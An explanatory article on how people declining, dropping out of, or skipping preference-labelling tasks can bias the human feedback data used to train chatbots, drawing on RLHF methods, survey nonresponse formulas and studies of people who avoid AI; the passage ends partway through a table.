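# How refusal to participate skews human preference data used for AI value learning

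## How people's choices become training data, and how people stay out of it

Preference data record which of two or more AI outputs, or courses of action, a person chose or rated higher. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data to train models to favour answers that people like. The people who label or compare items for this purpose are called annotators, and most of them work online for pay.

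Every record in a preference dataset comes from someone who agreed to take part. Other people turn the work down, leave partway, object to the question or skip single items, and the dataset lacks the choices they would have made. Their absence does little harm if they would have chosen much as the others did, but if their values differ, the trained system leans towards the values of those who stayed. Few researchers have studied refusal in preference labelling directly, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and online experiments.

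### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank possible answers to a prompt. Second, where several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority. Third, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

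In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found the same basic set-up in all of them. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs). In the same year, Anthropic had workers chat with a model and, at each turn, pick one of two answers to continue with.

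Either way, the fitting works on pairs. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one option over the other:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *A* and *B* are two answers to it, and *A* ≻ *B* means that the person prefers *A*. The reward model's scores for the two answers are *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*), and *e* is the constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives *A* a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the model, the developer adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 recorded choices on a pair went to *A*, fitting moves the gap towards 1, regardless of who made those choices. The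 formula has no variable for the person choosing, and it allows only two outcomes, so it cannot represent someone choosing neither answer.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Many later projects use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. DPO doesn't change who supplies the pairs. It is hard to tell from outside how much human data the newest systems still use. Companies now generate much of their training data with other models, and Chalkidis found no account in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 documentation of whether or how they used human choices.

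*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF: each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and combining many people's choices recovers the right signal when they disagree. Refusal to participate weakens another assumption, which the paper doesn't list, that the people who answered chose as those who refused would have chosen.

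### Whose preferences the data should stand for

A dataset is biased only relative to some target population, and nobody has settled which population that is. In a footnote to *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) ask whether it is the people who regularly use the models or the people whom the models affect, and leave the question to later work. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) were still asking it in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for opinion researchers.

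Who counts as missing depends on whom the sample is meant to represent. A retired farmer in Brazil who has never used a chatbot is missing if the sample is meant to represent Brazilians, but not if it is meant to represent only chatbot users. She is also missing if it is meant to represent everyone chatbots affect, because her bank or clinic may use one.

How much refusal matters also depends on what annotators are for. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own, as a sort of miniature legislature. Coyne calls worries about representation misplaced if annotators merely extend the developer's judgement. OpenAI's team took this approach with InstructGPT, writing that they were aligning the model to their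 own preferences as researchers. Gathering evidence about community opinion requires roughly the sample that a poll would. Refusal does most damage where annotators are supposed to have authority, because their main claim to decide anything is that they were drawn at random and represent the public.

Some research teams do specify whose preferences they are collecting. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people to fill in a background survey and then rate chatbot answers. They matched two of their samples to UK and US census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 residents of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared answers and were told to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric.

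### One task, followed from invitation to dataset

Suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot should talk about assisted dying, and its target population is the adults of one country. It posts a job on a crowdwork platform in which workers read forty pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair.

Most adults in the country have no account on the platform and never see the job, so they have not refused it. Survey researchers call this a coverage problem. Better pay or friendlier wording for people already on the platform would not fix it.

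*Declining* means never starting a task despite an invitation or the chance to join, as when a hospice nurse who has an account reads the task description and closes the page. Survey researchers call this unit nonresponse, and it can be large. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,187 US residents on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. A week later they invited them to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly pulled from company reports. Only 1,230 (39%) completed the task, and the team recruited other Prolific workers to make up the shortfall. The participants were practised (the median had done 523 earlier jobs) and the task was factual, so the figure shows how many people can be lost, but not whether their values kept them away. Those who didn't complete the task also include both people who ignored the invitation and people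 who began and gave up.

*Dropout* means starting a task or study and leaving before its end, or not returning for a later round. A student who starts the assisted-dying job, finds the sixth pair upsetting and closes the window has dropped out. In PRISM, 1,500 participants filled in a background survey, but 104 of them did not go on to chat with models and rate the answers. Dropout is harder to identify in much other labelling, which has no fixed end and lets workers stop when they choose. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Someone who completed three may have stopped because the content disgusted them, or may just have had something else to do.

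*Rejecting the choice* means objecting to the options or the premise of a question rather than picking an option. For example, a man with strong religious convictions may be shown two answers that both treat assisted dying as a matter of personal choice, which he does not believe it is. Whether the company collecting the data learns of his objection depends on the response format. A forced choice is a format with no way to answer "neither", "equal" or "I object", so he has to either click on an answer he rejects or quit. The data then do not distinguish him from people who preferred that answer or who quit for other reasons.

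*Skipping* means taking part but giving no answer on a single item, as when an annotator completes a job but passes over one pair that depends on a point of medical law she knows nothing about. Answering "don't know" or "cannot compare" also counts as skipping. Eckman and colleagues point out that many labelling tasks offer no such option. The developers of one early system did offer "cannot compare", but they deleted those answers.

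The company then excludes more people through screening tests, attention checks and data filters. This differs from refusal because these people were willing to answer, but it can remove the same kinds of people. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared applicants' judgements with those of its own researchers, and Coyne notes a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. An applicant who disagrees with the researchers about what is offensive may fail such a test because of the same views that lead someone else to decline to take part.

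*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the model, compares the screened annotators with a second group hired from the same vendors without the screening test. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so screening had not produced a more uniform group. Both groups leave out people who never sign up with such vendors.

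Removing annotators after they have answered can change the results considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They treat inconsistency as a sign that a person may have no real preference, but someone who objects to the questions and clicks at random would also be inconsistent. Developers also discard some answers while keeping the people who gave them. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's annotators to mark ties and then dropped the tied pairs, and Anthropic in 2022 left out ties and the weakest preferences.

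*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment in which people talked with a voice AI, gives an unusually full count of participant losses. Of 1,082 people who accepted the job on Prolific, 192 never entered the survey, 17 left before the first attention check, and three failed it. Of the remaining 870, 186 did not finish, 41 withdrew their submissions, nine failed a second attention check, and 18 were lost to a timeout, missing responses or transcripts, or an incoherent conversation, leaving 616. The paper reports attrition of 29%, based on the 870, but the rate is 43% if all 1,082 are included. It describes the losses as largely random, partly because dropout did not differ clearly between experimental conditions (p = 0.064). However, that result does not show that the people who left held the same views as those who stayed. The count also excludes people who declined the job, because it starts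 with those who accepted.

### Labelling as a kind of survey

Eckman and colleagues argue that labelling resembles filling in a web questionnaire, because a person sees a prompt and some answer options and picks one. The result then depends on whether the answer reflects the person's judgement and whether the people answering reflect the population. Survey researchers class misread questions, mental shortcuts and opinions made up on the spot as errors of measurement. Refusal belongs with errors of representation, because it leaves people out of the data.

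Their central claim is that selection bias arises when people's willingness to label correlates with the label they would give. In their example, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes is more willing than most people to label photographs of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation in them. Her labels may all be honest, but the driver who parks there skips the task, so the dataset ends up with too many violation labels. The size of this skew depends on how strong the correlation is.

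There is good evidence that labellers' traits affect their labels. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which age and education influenced whether people saw a Wikipedia comment as an attack, and in which conservative labellers were less likely to flag anti-Black language. Other researchers trained models on labels from different groups and got different predictions. Even in the emissions task, where every question had a correct answer, Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes. There is also evidence that crowdworkers differ from the public. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for instance, are younger and poorer than the US population. But the evidence lacks a direct measurement of whether the traits that keep people away from preference labelling also change what they would choose. Eckman and colleagues expect such a link for many tasks, which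 is reasonable, but they did not measure one.

The comparison with surveys has limits. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, while labellers answer nearly the same question repeatedly about other things. Pollsters want to know what share of a population holds a view, while developers want a model that predicts labels on new material. In their 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues add that about three annotators per item are too few to form a representative panel, and that expertise matters more anyway for specialist tasks. These are fair reasons not to require a poll-quality sample for every comparison, but they are weaker reasons to excuse the dataset as a whole, which still has to reflect the population's views across thousands of items. Asking people which answer they prefer is also much closer to an opinion poll than asking them whether a photograph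 shows a bicycle.

### What datasets record

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers gave the source of recruits for 90.4% of tasks and the number of labelled items for 86.0%, but mentioned annotator training for only 18.7%. The audit's 26 categories include the screening of crowdworkers and the filtering of labels after collection, but none covers how many people declined, dropped out or skipped an item. The audit therefore cannot show how often papers report refusal.

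PRISM records non-participation better than most preference datasets. Its files mark the people who did only the survey, and its forms offered "Prefer not to say" on demographic questions and "N/A" on statements about a model's performance. However, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which used PRISM to test training on demographically balanced panels, removed the survey-only participants because they had no conversations to train on. The same paper notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographic detail as fine as PRISM's. Without it, an outsider cannot check whether the annotators match the population on age or education, let alone on values.

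Less information is available about commercial models. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and who these workers are is still an open question. Chalkidis found reasonable detail on hiring and screening for a few projects from 2022 and 2023, but very little for later ones. Of the six model families in that review, only Anthropic's Claude had a public preference dataset, with about 160,000 comparisons. Each entry pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and the dataset has no entries for people who declined.

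## When missing people bias a result, and by how much

Nonresponse bias is the average answer among the people who took part minus the average in the whole target population. When annotators choose between two chatbot responses, the average is the share who prefer a given response. If 55% of the population prefers response X but 46% of the annotators do, the bias is −9 percentage points. Its size depends on how many people are missing and how differently they would have answered.

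### The objector example

Suppose the company asking about assisted dying invites every adult in the country to compare two answers, X and Y. Thirty percent of them object to the task on moral grounds. If pressed to choose, 90% of the objectors would prefer X, the more cautious answer, compared with 40% of everyone else. Only 20% of the objectors take part, compared with 60% of everyone else.

| Per 1,000 adults | Number | Prefer X | Take part | Take part and prefer X |
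|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors | 300 | 270 | 60 | 54 |
| Others | 700 | 280 | 420 | 168 |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 480 | 222 |

In the population, 55% prefer X and 45% prefer Y. Only 222 of the 480 participants (46.25%) prefer X, so a reward model fitted to their choices would score Y higher. The estimate of support for X has a bias of −8.75 points, even though every participant answered honestly and the 48% response rate is higher than the 39% that Beck and colleagues got for their emissions task.

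A narrower gap in participation would also flip the result. If 60% of the others take part, Y wins when fewer than 35% of objectors do.

### Three formulas for the same error

Let *f* be the share of the population that took part, here 0.48. The population average is a weighted average of the participants' mean, $\bar Y_r$, and the missing people's mean, $\bar Y_m$, with weights *f* and 1 − *f*. Subtracting it from the participants' mean gives

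$$\text{bias} = (1-f)\,(\bar Y_r - \bar Y_m)$$

The bias is the nonresponse rate times the gap between those who answered and those who did not. In the example, 328 of the 520 missing people (63.1%) prefer X. The gap is therefore −16.8 points, and multiplying it by the nonresponse rate of 0.52 gives a bias of −8.75 points.

The gap in this formula can change when the nonresponse rate does, which is easy to overlook. Suppose participation falls to a tenth of its former level in both groups, to 2% of objectors and 6% of the others. The nonresponse rate rises from 52% to 95.2%, but the gap shrinks to −9.2 points because the nonrespondents now include nearly everybody. The bias therefore stays at −8.75 points.

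A second formula makes it clearer why. It gives each person a participation probability, *π*, and it goes back to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem in 1988. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, a study of European surveys, use it to define nonresponse bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, Y)}{\bar\pi}$$

Here *Y* is 1 for someone who prefers X and 0 for anyone else, and $\bar\pi$ is the mean participation probability. The covariance is the mean of *π* times *Y*, minus the product of their means. In the example that is 0.222 − 0.48 × 0.55 = −0.042, and dividing by 0.48 gives −0.0875. Cutting everyone's participation to a tenth reduces the covariance and the mean by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The bias arises because objectors are a third as likely as others to take part.

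Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaced the probability with the plain record of what happened: *R* is 1 for a person who took part and 0 for a person who did not. A covariance equals the correlation of two quantities times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing by *f* leaves

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

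Here *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and preferring X, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers, which for a two-way choice is largest when opinion splits evenly. In the example, the three factors are −0.169, 1.041 and 0.497, and their product is again −0.0875.

Because the covariance formula is built on probabilities, it gives the error to expect on average. Meng's identity gives the exact error of one particular dataset, including the part due to chance. It holds however people came to be in the data, so it applies to a crowdwork platform as well as to a random sample. With a platform, though, *ρ* also reflects the people who have no account and never saw the job. Meng adds the condition that the recorded answers can be trusted.

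### Why more annotators do not help

A correlation of −0.17 looks harmless. Meng converts it into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would typically be wrong by as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

In the objector example, the company's estimate is about as good as one from 32 people picked at random, even though the company would have 19.2 million answers in a country of 40 million adults.

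More realistically, suppose the company invites 10,000 of the 40 million adults at random and 4,800 respond. Now *f* is 0.00012, and the correlation across the whole population shrinks to about −0.002, because hardly anyone is in the data, whatever their views. The expected error from refusal is still −8.75 points and corresponds to the same 32 people. A correlation of this kind therefore means little unless we also know what share of the population is in the data.

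Adding annotators makes a biased result look more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Someone who treated the 4,800 as a random sample would report 46.25%, give or take 1.4 points, a range that excludes the true 55%. With only 48 annotators, the margin would be about 14 points and the range would include it.

Elections let researchers check for this bias because the true result is eventually known. Meng used a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would give an estimate as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

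Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 adults chosen to resemble the US population. The correlation between responding and supporting Trump was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 among those confirmed to have voted. Texas's 4,222 respondents gave an estimate as accurate as a random sample of 19 would, and Wyoming's 88 were equivalent to a random sample of 17. Effective sample sizes ranged from 12 to 22 across the states.

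Those figures probably overstate the harm done by refusal. Chooi did not use the survey's final weights, which are partly based on the election result, and the effective sizes count respondents who never voted. Misreporting may also contribute, because a Trump voter who answered the survey but hid that preference would add to the apparent nonresponse. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, a 2021 paper that applies the same method, points out that when answers contain errors, the calculated quantity is no longer simply a correlation with taking part, although the effective sample size remains valid.

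### Ignorable and non-ignorable refusal

Refusal is ignorable if it is unrelated to the answer once the researcher accounts for known characteristics such as age, and non-ignorable if it still depends on the answer. Even ignorable refusal can badly distort the raw figures, but the researcher knows enough to correct the distortion.

Whether refusal is ignorable depends on what the company knows about people, even if their behaviour stays the same. In the objector example, 40% of the people who prefer X take part, compared with 57% of those who prefer Y. But whichever answer they prefer, 20% of objectors and 60% of the others take part. If the company knows who objects, and knows that objectors are 30% of the population, the refusal is ignorable and reweighting can recover the true 55%. If it knows only age and sex, and objectors are equally common among young and old, men and women, the refusal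 is non-ignorable, and matching the sample to the census on age and sex leaves the answer at 46.25%.

Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, describes two ways non-ignorable refusal arises. An unmeasured trait may affect both participation and the answer, as when people with little trust in others avoid pollsters and also lean towards a particular candidate. Or the answer itself may affect participation, as when a candidate's supporters are less willing to talk to pollsters because of whom they support. Both could happen in labelling. Distrust of technology companies might keep someone off a crowdwork platform and also affect which chatbot answers that person likes. A labeller who is shown two answers about assisted dying and finds both offensive may leave for that reason.

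Researchers cannot tell from the collected data which situation they are in. Bailey gives the example of a poll that finds 40% approval of a politician. True approval could be 60% if approvers are reluctant to respond, or 20% if they are keen to. Meng explains that because everyone in the sample took part, the sample contains no direct information about how taking part relates to the answer. Pollsters can calculate that correlation after the votes are counted, but chatbot developers have no such count and need outside evidence about the people who did not take part.

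### One survey, many biases

Bias depends on the question, because every formula above includes the answers to a particular one. The same set of participants can be nearly perfect for one question and useless for another. In the example, objectors are 30% of the population but only 60 of the 480 participants, or 12.5%. This shortfall of 17.5 points is the same for every question the company asks. The bias on any one question is the shortfall multiplied by how far objectors and others differ on it. The rows below keep the same participants and change only the question.

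| The two answers concern | Objectors preferring X | Others preferring X | Population | Participants | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | 90% | 40% | 55% | 46.25% | −8.75 |
| Embryo research | 10% | 40% | 31% | 36.25% | +5.25 |
| The tone of a complaint letter | 45% | 40% | 41.5% | 40.6% | −0.9 |
| A sum, where X is correct | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Each pair in a preference dataset has its own bias of this kind. These biases can run in opposite directions and cancel out, so an average over the whole dataset may look accurate even when the results on assisted dying and embryo research are both skewed. If most of the pairs concern spreadsheets and complaint letters, those errors will be even harder to see in the average.

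Chooi's election data contain a real example of this. Among all respondents, taking part had almost no correlation with supporting Kamala Harris, but the same people badly under-represented support for Trump. After adjustment for turnout, a small correlation in Harris's favour also appeared. A 2013 review by the US National Academies cites a national health survey with a component that photographed people's eyes to study diabetes. Nonrespondents to that component were 59% more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey. Their absence would distort an estimate of how many people are ill, but not necessarily an estimate of something unrelated to health.

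### What response rates predict

A survey's response rate is a poor guide to its bias, though survey organisations usually publish it and readers often treat it as a grade for quality. If 5% of objectors and 5% of the others took part, there would be no bias on average. If higher pay raised participation among the others from 60% to 90% but left objectors at 20%, the response rate would rise from 48% to 69% while the bias grew from −8.75 to −10.7 points. A high response rate is still worth having because it limits how large the bias can be, but the actual bias may be anywhere below that limit.

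The best-known evidence is a 2008 meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva of 959 estimates of nonresponse bias from 59 studies. They found very little correlation between a study's response rate and the bias in its estimates, according to the survey methodology post *response rates and responsive design* (2017). Much of the variation in bias was between estimates based on the same respondents in the same study, as one would expect if bias differs from question to question.

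Response rates still have some value as a sign of bias. In *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalyzed the same data, giving each of the 59 studies an overall bias score. These scores were more closely related to response rates than the biases in individual estimates had been, though the strength of the relationship depended somewhat on how the score was calculated. They concluded that some studies are more biased than others across their estimates, and that raising response rates can reduce a study's average bias. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in a separate meta-analysis of 69 papers, also linked higher response rates to less bias. A low response rate is therefore a reasonable ground for suspecting a dataset as a whole, but poor evidence about bias in any given question.

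Jabkowski and colleagues analyzed 776 surveys from four cross-national European projects between 1999 and 2020. Response rates fell by 7 to 8 percentage points a decade, but average bias did not increase, and surveys with lower response rates were not detectably more biased. In one project, the response rate dropped from about 56% to 43%. They calculate that this drop would have raised the bias on an evenly split question from around 4 percentage points to almost 6 if the correlation between responding and the answer had been a constant 0.1.

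The weak point is how they measured bias. In two-person households made up of a man and a woman, women are half of the members by definition, so a survey in which they are 56% of the respondents from such households has missed some of the men. This test needs no outside data, and it did find problems. Between 20% and 25% of the surveys in each project deviated from one half by more than chance would normally allow, when about 5% would be expected to. But the test checks only the balance of men and women, and only among people in couples. If men and women were equally likely to be objectors, a survey that had lost most of its objectors could still pass. The score also divides the deviation by its standard error, so the same deviation counts for less in a smaller sample.

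The paper cautions that these were high-quality surveys with fairly high response rates (the median was between 47% and 60%, depending on the project), and that extra effort by survey staff may have offset the decline. The surveys also began with random samples of the public, whereas preference labelling usually begins with people who signed up to a platform, so the results offer only weak reassurance about preference data.

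The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg sends yearly questionnaires on politics, media and society to a random sample of Swedish residents. Its response rate fell from 62% in 1993 to 43% in 2023. Because the sample comes from the population register, researchers know the age, birthplace and marital status even of people who never reply. Older, married and Swedish-born people were more likely to respond, and people born outside Europe were much less likely. In a related study of the 2022 election, which also had records of schooling, education was the strongest predictor of response.

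Some of these differences have widened. An index of how far the respondents' mix of birth years departs from the population's rose from 0.50 in 1993 to 1.74 in 2023. Willingness to take part fell in every generation, and the increase was not caused by reluctant younger generations replacing willing older ones.

The R-indicator, a broader measure, changed much less. It summarises how evenly participation is spread across known characteristics, and equals 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the participation probabilities, so a perfectly even response scores 1. The SOM surveys scored 0.70 in 2015 and 0.66 in 2023. In the election study, the version of the questionnaire with the highest response rate (45%) had the worst score, 0.64, while the version with the lowest rate (34%) scored 0.67. Three versions are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the general finding that a higher response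 rate does not guarantee a more even response.

However, stable scores are not necessarily good. The imaginary country in the objector example would score 0.63, so participation in Sweden varies almost as much between kinds of people as it does there. This variation biases a result only if the groups who respond less would answer the question differently. Researchers can often check this for age, birthplace and education, and adjust for it. But the registers don't record trust in government or moral convictions, so researchers can't use them to tell whether Swedes who ignore the questionnaire differ in their values from people of the same age and background who fill it in.

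## People who decline the invitation

Finding out whether people who decline labelling work hold different values from those who accept it would require measuring the values of both groups. A search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that did this for preference labelling, though older or less visible work may exist. The closest substitute is a German pilot study from June 2026, which asked people whether they would join a survey panel that uses AI.

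### A panel that language models would learn from

A panel is a group of people who agree to answer surveys repeatedly. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by GESIS, a German social science institute, for a panel in which people and language models would share the work. The models would learn from members' answers and then fill in answers to questions that the researchers had not asked everyone. Members would also label material, for example by judging whether short texts are populist. The models would be meant to imitate members, whereas chatbots are meant to please users, but developing either involves asking the public for judgements that an AI can learn from.

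For the pilot, the team invited 6,032 Prolific members who lived in Germany and spoke fluent German. Of these, 1,260 started the survey and 1,201 completed it. The other 4,772 did not necessarily refuse, because the team closed recruitment once it had about 1,200 responses. The team therefore learned nothing from the pilot about people who ignored the invitation. The pilot's evidence comes from people who completed one survey and said what they would do about a future one.

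Among them, 83% said they would probably join an ordinary panel and 69% a hybrid one. The share who were "very likely" to join fell more sharply, from 42% for the ordinary panel to 26% for the hybrid.

Romberg and colleagues then compared the willing 69% with the unwilling 31%. On a five-point scale of attitudes to AI, the willing averaged 3.63 and the unwilling 3.13. The willing also placed themselves further right politically (4.86 against 4.26, on a scale from 1 to 11) and were more often male. The two groups did not detectably differ in education. By a rough calculation from the test statistics, the gap in attitudes to AI is about 0.6 of a standard deviation and the political gap is under 0.3.

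If everyone did as they said, the panel would be 0.16 points more favourable to AI than the full group of respondents (a nonresponse rate of 0.31 times a gap of 0.50) and 0.19 points further right. These shifts are modest, and the political one might improve the sample. Both groups are left of the scale's midpoint of 6, and the team notes that Prolific's members tend to lean left. Losing some of the most left-wing members would partly offset that lean.

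The pilot is weaker evidence about labelling than it first appears. People do not always do what they say they will, and everyone in the pilot had already joined Prolific. The unwilling 31% probably include many people who dislike panels of any kind, since 17% were unlikely to join even the ordinary one. The comparison does not separate them from people whom the AI put off. The question behind the 69% also described AI that helps members answer, adds information or answers in their place, but did not say that the AI would learn from them. People who object to AI answering in their place might still be willing to train it.

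In a later part of the survey, each participant rated two imaginary versions of the panel. Only this part described the AI as learning from members' answers, and it did so for every version. The versions differed in whether the AI handled sensitive information such as religion and political views, whether it acted without instructions, and whether members earned €13.90 or €20.85 an hour. Participants were much more willing to join when the information wasn't sensitive, the AI waited for instructions and the pay was high than when all three were reversed, though a notable share would have joined even then. Because that comparison changes all three features at once, it can't show whether better pay alone would persuade people who object to the AI.

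### Moral opposition to AI

A general attitude scale does not separate people who find AI useless from people who think it is morally wrong. This matters when recruiting annotators, because higher pay might persuade someone who finds AI useless but is less likely to persuade someone who thinks nobody should build it.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint with the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello as first author, reports four studies of such opposition. In the surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, which Marginal Revolution's summary, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), lists as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants were opposed, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of moral conviction.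 They said benefits would not change their view, objected to a little AI as much as to a lot, and thought it wrong in other societies as well as their own.

Attitudes to the different uses were also correlated closely enough that one underlying score could account for them. If the same general attitude kept people away from labelling, they would be missing from jobs about spreadsheets as well as those about assisted dying. The researchers also found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. So a company that asked people why they declined might hear about privacy or accuracy, fix both, and still recruit hardly any of them.

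The last study measured behaviour. After gaps of 75 and 573 days, the researchers gave earlier participants a task in which using AI was to their advantage. AI use was 42% lower for each additional standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score. At that rate, someone two standard deviations above the average would use AI about a third as much as an average person. The long delay helps rule out that participants were just acting in line with recent answers.

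### Americans who never use chatbots

Many people avoid AI without any obvious moral objection. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults that February, found that 51% never use chatbots. The figure was 34% among people under 30 and 77% among those aged 65 or over.

Pew offered the non-users five possible reasons and asked how much each one applied to them.

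| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Do not trust them to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

The list includes no moral objections, so the survey did not measure how many non-users have one. Some of the people who cited privacy or accuracy may also have had moral objections, given how the moralizers in the other study explained themselves. Most non-users (67%) said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who were not at all likely to.

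Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Attention to Non-Adopters*. They interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never used chatbots and found that many wanted to learn but struggled with the technology or had nobody to show them. The two results are compatible, because people who agree to an hour-long video interview about chatbots are probably more curious than the average non-user. Interviews with 23 people also can't establish how common a view is.

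The same team surveyed 136 light users or non-users and 94 regular users on Prolific. Women, rural residents and people without a two-year degree were less likely to be regular users. The groups also wanted help with different things. Light users and non-users were more than four times as likely to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to include caring for others. But we can't infer from these differences in need which of two answers to the same request each group would prefer.

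The most useful finding for preference data is that Prolific participants are much more likely than the general public to have used a chat model. In September 2025, fewer than 5% of 500 US participants told Zhou and colleagues that they had never used one. In June of that year, 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. Some of them may have used another chatbot, but that cannot explain much of such a large gap. Even by Pew's later figure of 51%, non-users are about ten times as common among the public as they were in that sample.

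### From not using AI to not labelling for it

None of this research measured whether people who avoid AI also refuse to label data for it, but it is plausible that they do. To someone who thinks chatbots are wrong, helping to train one seems worse than using one. Labelling can also require a fairly deliberate choice to join the industry. The annotators for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* came from a platform that specializes in labelling data for machine learning, and were paid $28 to $90 an hour. People who object to AI have a reason not to sign up for such a platform, even at that pay.

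But using AI and labelling for it differ in ways that could weaken the link or reverse it. Labellers are paid and have some influence over how the system behaves. A teacher who thinks chatbots harm children may refuse to use one but still be glad of the chance to make it more careful. Many of Pew's non-users simply weren't interested or didn't know how to use a chatbot, and neither reason would do much to stop someone from reading two answers and picking one. Every opponent counted in the moralization studies had agreed to take part in research about AI, and some came back months later to do a task that involved it. Opponents who refuse to take part in such research would be missing from those studies, so their number can't be estimated from them.

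People can also be lost before a company sends any invitations. If almost everyone on Prolific has used a chatbot, most non-users are already missing. By the definitions used so far, this is mainly a coverage problem, although someone who stays off a platform because it serves AI companies has in effect declined every job on it. A study that compared only invited members who accepted with those who declined could find no difference in values even if the platform as a whole was unrepresentative.

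Suppose moralization were related to labelling as it is to AI use, with each additional standard deviation cutting a person's chance of taking part by 42%, and suppose moralization scores followed a bell curve. The average score among participants would then be 0.54 standard deviations below the population's, according to the covariance formula (ln 0.58 ≈ −0.54, where 0.58 is the fraction of participation left after a 42% cut). The resulting error in the preference data would depend on how strongly moralization was correlated with the choice in question. If the public were evenly split between answers X and Y, and moralization had a correlation of 0.3 with preferring X, the share preferring X would be about 8 percentage points too low in the data. With a correlation of 0.05, the error would be little more than 1 point.

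The true correlations are unknown and, like the biases in the objector example, must vary from pair to pair. It is easy to imagine a high correlation for a pair in which a chatbot tells a lonely user that it cares about them.

### What reluctant survey respondents are like

Survey researchers have longer experience measuring people who would rather not take part. One method is to go back to people who refused and persuade some of them to answer. Billiet, Philippens and colleagues, in *Estimation of Nonresponse Bias in the European Social Survey* (2007), compared such converted refusers with people who had agreed straight away. They used first-round data from 2002 and 2003 for the five countries with at least 100 converted refusers.

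The clearest difference was in how threatened people felt by immigrants, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Converted refusers | Average threat, agreed straight away | Average threat, refused at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 115 | 5.04 | 4.81 |
| Great Britain | 117 | 5.30 | 5.74 |
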